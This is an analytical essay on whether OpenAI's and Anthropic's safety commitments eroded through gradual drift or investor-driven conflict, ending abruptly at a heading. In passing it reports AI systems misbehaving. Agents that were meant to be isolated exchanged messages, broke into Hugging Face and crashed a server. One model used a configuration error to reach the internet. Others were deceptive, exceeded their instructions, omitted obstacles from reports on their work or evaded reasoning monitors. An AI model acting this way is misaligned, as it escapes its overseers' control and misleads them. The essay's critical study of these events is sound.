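Sarkar and Faik's only worked example is hypothetical, and their conclusion about it is questionable. In the example, a university hires an outside company to provide an AI tutor. The university's public statements describe the tutor as a complement to human tutors, while its internal plans mention savings on graduate students' labour. Sarkar and Faik call this a hybrid of market and professional logics, citing the long contract as evidence of durability and the market reasons for the project as evidence of integration. But both facts show only that the market logic is strong, not that professional teaching standards shaped the decision. The gap between the public statements and the internal plans looks more like hijacking.

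Another method in the same framework counts words and phrases in an organisation's documents to find which logic dominates. This would be misleading here, because a company that had merely adopted the language of safety would score well.

The three indicators can still reveal a change if they are used carefully. An analyst who applies them to the same company at two dates may find that safety once governed release decisions but was later mentioned only in speeches. That would be evidence of erosion, but either gradual or conflict-driven drift could produce the same change.

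### The records that would settle most

Four kinds of internal record would do more than any amount of public comment.

| Record | What it could show | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | What directors knew, whether they voted, and whether anyone dissented | Formal minutes can leave out the argument. |
| Redlined drafts, which mark every deletion and insertion | Who first proposed removing the commitment, and whether anyone put it back | People may have settled the matter before drafting began. |
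| Investor agreements | Whether money depended on the change | The real demand may have been oral or in a separate letter. |
| Exit interviews | Whether the people who left had defended the commitment | Someone who still owns shares may stay polite, and the interviewer works for the company. |

The redlined drafts would probably be the most useful evidence. If the staff who run the tests made the first deletion and nobody restored the words, a fight is unlikely. If a lawyer deleted the eight weeks, the head of testing put them back and an executive removed them again, the drafts show that there was a dispute and who won it. They also record what people did at the time, whereas an interview depends on what people remember or choose to tell.

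Investor agreements come next, because they can help distinguish investor pressure from coincidence. In the invented example, finding the funding term shifted the odds toward conflict-driven erosion by a factor of five. Finding no such term would shift them toward gradual drift by a factor of only 1.8, because the probability of its absence is 0.9 under gradual drift and 0.5 under conflict.

Board minutes and exit interviews are most useful together. If the minutes record routine approval of a decision, that suggests gradual erosion when the people who resigned that month never mentioned it, but conflict when three of them gave it as their reason for leaving.

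Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish these files, which may contain trade secrets and private information about employees, but they could let an outside evaluator read them in confidence. A company that changed a rule for good reasons would gain from this, because the drafts and minutes should show that the new safety finding came before the first edit. The start and end dates of each test would be even easier to release. They would show whether testing had slipped before the company changed the written rule, and would be of little use to competitors.

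## Which pattern does OpenAI's record fit?

Neither gradual nor conflict-driven erosion fits OpenAI's whole record. The cap on investors' returns ended after a public dispute in which investors had contractual leverage, while the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings changed several times without any known dispute. In 2026, with far more money at stake, OpenAI also paused training and cancelled the release of a model, which doesn't look like a steady decline of either kind.

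### The charity and its first investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity because they feared how a profit motive would affect the development of powerful AI. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) describes a 2015 email in which Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that a for-profit company such as Google should not be the one to build it. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, stated that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicated its property to research on safe AI. Two years later, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions for shareholders' benefit. Of these statements, only the certificate had legal force.

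Musk gave $38 million, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the $137 million in cash that OpenAI says it received from donors. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he left in 2018 after failing to win over the other leaders in a dispute over control. This conflict between a funder and managers was not conflict-driven drift, because the funder lost. It may still have made the next step more likely, because OpenAI lost a major donor shortly before it decided that donations could not pay for its work.

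In 2019 the pressure came from the cost of computing. According to Latsonas, Altman said the charity had not managed to raise enough money and would draw on "some of the benefits of capitalism". OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the charity's control. Microsoft invested but got no seat on the charity's board, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. Every employee signed the agreement that put the Charter first, so the staff consented, at least formally. In *OpenAI's Fault Lines*, Collins-Burke credits the caps and the charity's authority with helping OpenAI avoid some common failings of shareholder companies, but raises concerns about Microsoft's influence.

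The first well-known objectors were several senior people who quit and founded Anthropic in 2021. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* calls them "rebels from OpenAI". Their stated commitment to safety suggests a dispute about it but doesn't establish what they had asked for or who refused. Their departure also makes any later lack of objections at OpenAI harder to interpret, because some of the people most likely to object had left.

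### The fight over Altman and the end of two safety teams

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. In the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit*, Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray, who study OpenAI's governance, attribute his return to pressure from investors, mainly Microsoft. Staff also wanted him back, so investors were probably only part of the reason.

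OpenAI's board and Altman were clearly in conflict, and the side with the money and the staff won. It is less clear that they were fighting over a safety commitment. The board complained about Altman's candour, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026) reports that testimony at the 2026 trial also centred on his integrity. Candour and safety overlap, because directors cannot enforce a safety promise if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them. But a board can also distrust a chief executive for reasons unrelated to safety.

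The end of the Superalignment team six months later involved a clearer dispute about safety. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

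Leike defended the commitment, then left and gave its neglect as his reason, as the conflict pattern predicts. His account is only one side, though, and OpenAI could argue that the other groups did the same work equally well. The promise of computing power is easier to check. Because OpenAI promised a share of what it already had, its later growth doesn't excuse a shortfall. OpenAI could show whether it kept the promise by publishing how much computing power the team and its successors received.

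OpenAI closed another group, its Mission Alignment team, in 2026. Ebrahim, citing the technology publication Platformer, treats the closure as a sign that profit now comes first. He reports no protest by the team's members, so the closure could be a quiet erosion of safety commitments or an ordinary reorganisation. Telling which would require knowing what the team did and who, if anyone, does that work now.

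### Funding that would turn into debt

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on unusual terms. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted into a more traditional for-profit company, whose investors could own shares without a cap on profits. If OpenAI had kept the cap, it would have owed its investors about 48 times what donors had given it in cash.

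According to Lawfare, Altman was by then exploring a plan to remove the charity's oversight altogether. Legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees objected in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Not For Private Gain, 2025). Some former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, also filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. The attorneys general mattered more than these objectors because they could try to block the conversion, and Latsonas reports that they raised this possibility with OpenAI.

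The restructuring gave something to both the charity and the investors. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control. That October it completed the restructuring after making 20 concessions to the attorneys general, mostly about the charity's powers and safety decisions. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. The charity still appoints the company's whole board. Ebrahim writes that it gave up nearly three quarters of its control, but that figure refers to its ownership.

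Altman defended the change in a letter to employees, writing that in 2015 the founders "did not have a detailed sense" of how they would accomplish the mission, and that the new arrangement was simpler and not a sale. OpenAI did need money, and two months after the restructuring the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. The debt clause is good evidence that investors demanded an end to the cap. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could not have raised enough with some kind of cap, because investors ask for better terms whenever they think they can get them.

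The cap mattered mainly if OpenAI became enormously successful. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026. If Microsoft still held 27%, its stake would be worth about $340 billion, about 24 times the $13.8 billion it had invested. That is well below the original limit of 100 times, although OpenAI had planned lower caps for later investors. So the restructuring may have cost the charity little so far. But the charity gave up its claim to nearly everything above the caps in a future where one company earns a large part of the world's income, which was the future the founders had worried about.

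The restructuring also changed the charity's purpose. The charity previously existed mainly to govern the company, as Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg explain in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). Now it also receives income and spends it on charitable work, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health programmes, disease research and resilience to AI. Eldar and Ørberg point out that this aligns the charity's interests with the investors', since both benefit from higher profits. The charity has an honourable reason to want those profits, because it expects to fund cures for diseases. Conflicts between the charity and investors could therefore become rarer even if the safety commitments are no better protected.

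### Six versions of a mission statement

American charities describe their mission in a public tax filing each year. Gioino printed the wording from OpenAI's nine filings under a headline citing six changes, but the filings contain six versions, which makes five changes.

| Filing for | Main change from the version before |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | The first version promises to benefit humanity without needing a financial return, to help the world build safe AI, and to share plans and capabilities openly. |
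| 2018–2019 | OpenAI removes the sentence about sharing openly. |
| 2020 | OpenAI makes small changes of wording. |
| 2021 | The aim becomes to build and deploy safe AI, where before it was to help the world build it. |
| 2022–2023 | OpenAI adds the word "safely" to the main aim. |
| 2024 | One sentence about benefiting all of humanity replaces the whole text. |

The last change cut the statement from 63 words to 13. It removed "safely", "safe" and the words about not needing a financial return. OpenAI filed that version in November 2025, a month after the restructuring.

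The word "safely" first appeared in OpenAI's filing for 2022, three years after the company took on investors. The safety wording therefore became slightly stronger before it disappeared, contrary to the popular account that OpenAI promised from the start to act "safely" and then dropped the word. OpenAI dropped openness earlier and quietly, which is closer to gradual drift.

The words about financial return also stayed in OpenAI's tax filings surprisingly long, up to the filing for 2023. OpenAI had already stated its mission without them in its April 2018 Charter, and it began offering investors a return a year later. Gradual drift predicts this kind of delay.

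A sentence in a tax form binds a company very little, so losing it matters less than losing the profit cap. Ebrahim replies that the loss still matters, because the new company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, and neither the charity's mission nor the company's now mentions safety. OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal", and its website still names safety as part of what the mission requires. Directors could cite the new wording to stop a dangerous model, since a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. They could also cite it to release one by arguing that people would benefit from having the model sooner, which would have been a little harder to argue under the old wording.

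### What the trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity he had funded into a business without his knowledge. The trial in Oakland ended on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person jury found unanimously that he had sued too late. The jurors concluded that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica, and the law gave him three years to sue. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Fortune (2026).

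The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that jurors had to skip that question on the verdict form if they found the claims late. The day after the verdict, Musk asked for a separate final judgment so he could appeal immediately. As of August, when Mondaq's account ends, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not appealed. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and court-ordered mediation was under way.

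OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit "a case of sour grapes", according to Semafor, and a tactic to slow down a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk owns a rival AI company, so this may well be true, but a plaintiff with selfish motives can still be right about what happened. PBS reports that the other founders said Musk had known of the plans all along, which undermines his claim that he was defending the charity and had been deceived.

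The best part of the defence is that nobody promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. The 2015 certificate restricted what the charity could do with its own property, and the charity still exists and holds assets, so OpenAI can plausibly say it kept that legal promise. It can't say the same of Altman's 2017 statement about shareholders, or of the profit cap it offered in 2019 as a substitute for having no shareholders.

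The trial also produced some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Zico Kolter, who chairs the charity's safety and security committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which is generally critical of OpenAI, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the dates and reasons are unknown. If Kolter is right, the charity's remaining power over safety had some practical effect.

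### A slow drift made up of disputes

Andhov and Murray's article *OpenAI: Governance for Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) finds gradual "mission drift" in OpenAI's move from charity to capped-profit company to public benefit corporation. At each stage, OpenAI adopted safeguards for its mission, which then came under pressure from a small group of key funders, commercial relationships and the need for capital.

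OpenAI's record combines the two patterns. Over ten years the change looks gradual, but some of the steps were sharp disputes that funders largely won. Each settlement also became the starting point for the next. In 2019 people were comparing a charity with no investors to a company that capped investors' returns, and the cap looked like a serious restriction. By 2024 they were comparing the capped company to an ordinary one, and the cap looked like an obstacle. Nobody had to propose moving from a charity to uncapped shares in one step, which would probably have met far more resistance.

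The foundation appoints the company's directors, and Kolter's committee delayed models, so Andhov goes too far when she says that the mission has moved to a foundation with "no direct control" over commercial operations. She and Murray are more convincing when they say that the people overseeing OpenAI are not independent enough of the people running it. All but one of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board when Ebrahim wrote. The article also cites OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the United States Department of War as evidence that a focus on revenue raises the risk of drift. A military contract might conflict with the mission, but it counts as erosion only if it breaks or weakens a particular promise.

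### Warning signs that staff learned to work around

The strongest evidence of gradual drift at OpenAI is Not For Private Gain's account of the weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In May a team noticed that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to an evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The software that monitors models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

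One employee admitted afterwards that related incidents "have been happening for a while". This resembles the shuttle programme, in which engineers repaired or explained each burned seal and the flights continued. Such a pattern can develop without any demand from investors. But the known warnings cover about two months, and staff may have misunderstood a new kind of failure. To show that OpenAI had come to treat such incidents as normal, an investigator would need to find that similar ones had once led it to stop its tests and later did not.

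OpenAI's safety policy was also falling behind its models. Its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, calls for OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised in the framework to review it at least once a year and to update it again before any model became Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical without having made that update.

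OpenAI responded to the danger by pausing some training and testing as Astra approached the threshold. In August it announced new safeguards and said it would revise the framework. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures just as it needed them. The timing matters because people who write a standard after building a model already know which standard the model can pass. In October OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to paying users, with the protections it had built for Astra.

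A new document had meanwhile weakened the policy less visibly. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it contains no duty to stop developing a Critical model, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI left the stricter framework in force, but California can penalise the company only for breaking the weaker one, which gives staff a legal reason to treat the stricter promises as optional.

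### Decisions against OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI stopped work more than once in the second half of 2026, whereas a steady erosion of its commitments should have brought more releases with fewer delays. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after cutting off internet access and having teams of agents attack its defences, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

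The pause was short, and outsiders could not fully check what it had achieved. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

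OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson credits OpenAI but objects that a private company should not be the one to make such a decision. That is a fair objection to the system, but OpenAI's decision is more impressive as evidence of its own commitments because no outside body ordered it.

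A better test is whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it described its work to users. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, and results for both models on the same tests would show whether it was. If it was hardly better, the standard probably slipped within two months.

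OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after that release, states that the company is slowing its releases, requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and now monitors all internal use of models that involves tools. These are real additions to what it had required in July. However, the pauses followed a public disaster, which is what usually interrupts normalisation. The pauses are evidence against the idea that OpenAI's commitments could only weaken, but they don't settle what happened before July.

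Altman also said at a developer conference in September 2026 that OpenAI would not list its shares until it could make confident safety claims about its models, according to Mint (2026). He argued that going public during a major change in what models can do might push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI had postponed its listing until the following year.

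The promise is easier to keep than it sounds while OpenAI can raise money privately, and it was seeking at least $30 billion that way when Altman spoke. Private investors can also press for changes, as they did with the debt clause. Altman also didn't define what would count as a confident claim. The promise will be tested if private money becomes scarce while the safety evidence is still weak.

People inside OpenAI were still arguing about safety in late November. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news outlet Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until they could be reliably controlled. Neither company had announced a general halt, but Pachocki's public call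 shows that OpenAI had not reached the stage at which nobody is left to object.

### Three events under the tests

The tests for distinguishing the patterns give different answers for three events.

| | Altman's dismissal and return, 2023 | End of the profit cap, 2024–2025 | Loss of "safely", filing for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resisted? | The charity's board | Former employees, outside experts and two attorneys general | Nobody, as far as is known |
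| Who prevailed? | Altman, with investors and staff behind him | Investors on the cap, critics on the charity's control | Whoever edited the filing |
| Strongest evidence | The board's decision and its reversal in four days | The clause that turned the funding into debt | The wording of each filing |
| What is missing | Proof that the dispute concerned a safety commitment | Drafts or minutes that discuss keeping some kind of cap | The drafts, and the editor's reasons |
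| Result | Conflict, but erosion undecided | Conflict-driven drift, probably | Undecided |

The profit cap is the clearest case. Gradual drift fails its hoop test because OpenAI abolished the cap in a single restructuring rather than loosening it with each funding round. The debt clause comes close to a smoking gun for investor pressure, since investors made their money conditional on the change, in writing, before it happened. Justified revision may still explain part of the change, because OpenAI needed more capital than its founders had foreseen. But OpenAI has not shown that a higher cap would have failed, and the charity's 26% stake is not equivalent to a claim on everything above the caps.

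The events of November 2023 easily pass the hoop test for conflict. They show that the charity's board could not use its most important power against a chief executive whom investors and staff supported. That would mean OpenAI carried out its commitment to charitable control less fully, even though the board kept the legal power. Whether a safety commitment also weakened depends on what the directors believed Altman had concealed, and the board's records would be the best evidence of that.

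The deletion of the word "safely" is harder to classify than critics suggest. The filing came a month after the restructuring, but the timing alone proves little. The new text is also the mission OpenAI had stated in its Charter since 2018, so someone may simply have copied it into the form. The deletion would then be a late correction of a document, as in gradual drift, and the important decision would have happened years earlier. Copying would not explain why OpenAI waited until the year of the restructuring, or why nobody kept the word. A marked-up draft showing that someone had tried to keep it would point to conflict instead.

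It is also unclear which pattern the two team closures fit. Leike's account makes conflict the more likely pattern for the Superalignment team, and figures for the computing power his team received could confirm or undermine that account. There is too little evidence about the Mission Alignment team to favour either pattern.

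## Which pattern does Anthropic's record fit?

Anthropic's record is closer to gradual drift than to conflict. It loosened its safety policy in steps over almost three years, and nobody has shown that anyone inside fought to stop it. The largest change, the end of its pledge to pause, fits neither pattern neatly, because it came in one rewrite that the company announced and defended in public. In 2026 Anthropic also refused demands from the Pentagon and suspended some of its own work, which the weakened policy didn't require.

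### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. It modelled the policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set out the protections required for models with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act without human help.

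The policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026. Versions 2.0 (October 2024) and 3.0 (February 2026) were rewrites, and six others made smaller edits. Anthropic (2026) offers marked-up copies of several small edits on its website but lists none for the two rewrites, which made most of the important changes. The table compares version 1.0 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

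| Subject | September 2023 | July 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Weaker |
| Next safety level | Define it before training models at the current one | No fixed levels for future models | Weaker |
| Money | Manage finances so that the company can afford a pause | No such clause | Lost |
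| Rivals' risky models | No excuse for accepting the same risk | A possible reason to go ahead, if the board and the company's outside trust approve | Weaker |
| What counts as a catastrophe | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats" | Narrower |
| Published assessments | Test results, where possible | A full risk report every three to six months | Stronger |
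| Outside review | None of the company's risk assessment | Required for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Stronger |
| Staff complaints | A reporting process by the time the company reached ASL-3 | Several channels, protection from retaliation and quarterly updates to the board | Stronger |

Anthropic gave up limits on what it may do and took on new duties to explain what it does. Explaining a risk can help others respond to it, but does not commit the company to avoiding it.

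In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic expected that a model able to automate AI research would need security against theft by governments. In version 3.4 it moved comparable security to its recommendations for the whole industry, while in its own plan it promises ambitious research projects on security. The table of dangers in version 3.4 has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic had never set a firm limit for them, but in version 2.0 it had promised to keep investigating whether it needed one.

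### A promise that lost its deadline

In 2023 Anthropic thought it was too early to define every safety level, so it promised to stay one level ahead by writing the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. That order would have kept it from adjusting the next standard to suit a finished model.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the task and removed that deadline. The company wrote that it was working on the ASL-4 thresholds and would add them to the policy. It still promised to check any ASL-3 model against those thresholds before deploying it, which implied a later deadline. The policy's changelog describes eleven notable changes, but not the removal of the original deadline.

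Anthropic ended the general promise in version 2.1, in March 2025. It explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentioned the new promise but not the end of the old one. Public criticism came in May 2025, when the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote about the change as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

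The practical loss for that model was fairly small. Version 2.1 had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and had split the threshold for automating AI research in two. Anthropic had therefore described some of the dangers beyond ASL-3 before it released Claude Opus 4, but it no longer had to do so for later levels.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since a model may be excellent at biology and mediocre at research. But it only supports replacing the levels, and doesn't explain why the new thresholds could come later. Reconsidering a list when safeguards change is a weaker duty than writing the next tests before training begins. This erosion of what the commitment required fits gradual drift quite well. The promise lost its deadline in one version and disappeared in the next, and there is no sign that anyone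 inside the company argued for keeping it.

### From a duty to pause to a conditional one

The pledge to pause was much more important. In 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its framework in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

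Other clauses made the pledge more credible. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it also ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

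The October 2024 version kept the pledge but gave managers alternatives. If the full ASL-3 protections weren't ready, the chief executive and another senior official could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic would withdraw a model only if those measures failed, which it considered unlikely. It would still pause training an equally capable model until its security was ready. The 2024 version also widened the exception for competitors. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, provided it admitted the overall risk and pressed the American government to act.

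Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. It separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding requirements went into the industry list, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

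Under the latest version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs.

Suppose four companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises then applies, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. Such a race is also when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to continue. It promises to consider pausing in other cases, and version 3.1 made clear that it remains free to do so, but it would have that freedom without a policy.

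### The reasons for dropping the pledge

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan made the same argument when explaining why Anthropic could not bind itself alone.

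This could be true, but Anthropic admitted that it had not yet faced the choice it feared. It gave up the pledge because it expected to face that choice. A board can similarly give way to investors before they ask for anything, but here Anthropic expected the pressure to come from competitors.

Anthropic had also considered this problem in 2023, when it refused to treat rivals' risky models as an excuse. The policy text doesn't show what the company had since learned about its rivals or about how much one company's pause could achieve.

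In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast". Version 1.0 did let the board approve changes, but his account of the warning fits the 2024 version better than the 2023 one, which described a far more extreme emergency.

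A better argument is Karnofsky's point that the old rule pressured staff to find that models were not dangerous. A softer rule might produce more honest risk assessments. But a company could reduce that pressure without dropping its promise to pause, by letting outsiders run the tests or judge the results.

Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation organisation, read a draft of version 3.0 and told Time magazine he worried that losing clear thresholds could let danger rise slowly, without any single moment that raised the alarm. His concern describes gradual drift fairly and identifies the main weakness of the new approach, because a written argument that risk is acceptable can become a little weaker with every model.

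The end of the pledge counts as erosion. Anthropic itself says the danger remains and is probably growing, yet the replacement requires less, is less binding and covers fewer situations. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge. It might have found a way to avoid pausing, in which case the new policy is a more honest description of its unwillingness to pause alone.

### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

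A company can also delay its obligations by changing the level of ability that triggers them. In 2024 Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or to dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating research. But it wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

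Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one that a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. After two further revisions, a model crosses the threshold in version 3.4 if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is the probable cause. A doubled pace would fit two ordinary years of progress into one, so if capability normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

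Moving from one junior researcher to the whole research staff is a large change. Anthropic also stated in July that the second condition would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically while other factors were slowing it down. For example, AI tools might double the pace of research that would otherwise have fallen to half its usual speed. Research would then be no faster than usual, so the condition would not be met.

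Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, which a flat trend doesn't show. The threshold makes sense as a definition of runaway acceleration, but it makes less sense as a trigger for protections against theft or against models pursuing dangerous goals, because those dangers depend on what a model can do, not on whether other parts of the industry have slowed down. Raising the threshold also postpones when the two promises to delay apply and when outside review becomes compulsory.

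Before Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the first of these on the day it described its difficulty with the threshold. Version 3.0 also has a separate category for AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, which covers some models well before they could replace a research department. The sabotage reports usefully replace part of what the old threshold did, but they don't require Anthropic to stop.

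The company's review of its first year under the policy contains smaller examples. Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months.
- It changed some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause might have required. The new policy removed the ambiguity.
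- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic began keeping track of such gaps.
- It hadn't designed the tests in one area to show a required safety margin. The new policy dropped the specific margin, because nobody could yet measure it with confidence.

In two of the four cases, Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it, as happens in gradual drift. It also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. Its reasons are plausible, though. Anthropic had found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods, and a margin that nobody can measure gives little protection. The company also published the lapses, which would be unlikely if its staff had stopped noticing them.

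The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal the model added little to that danger. The argument may be right, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in accepting it a week before it needed to meet the standard.

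### Where the policy became stricter

Since February 2026, most of the clear gains have concerned oversight. If Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, the board and its outside trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also describe how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, and admit when the total risk is high. Having to approve the report makes it harder for the board to claim later that it didn't know about the danger.

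Version 3.2 let the trust order an outside review and approve the reviewers. The policy also requires another organisation to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures. In version 3.4 the company promised to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it no longer has to give the complete text to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but the change leaves fewer people who could notice that a report had left out something important.

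These additions are evidence against simple decline, because a company drifting towards profit without noticing would have little reason to give outsiders more access to its reasoning. They also make future erosion easier to detect, since readers can compare successive reports. But in ordinary cases, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

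### What departing staff have and have not said

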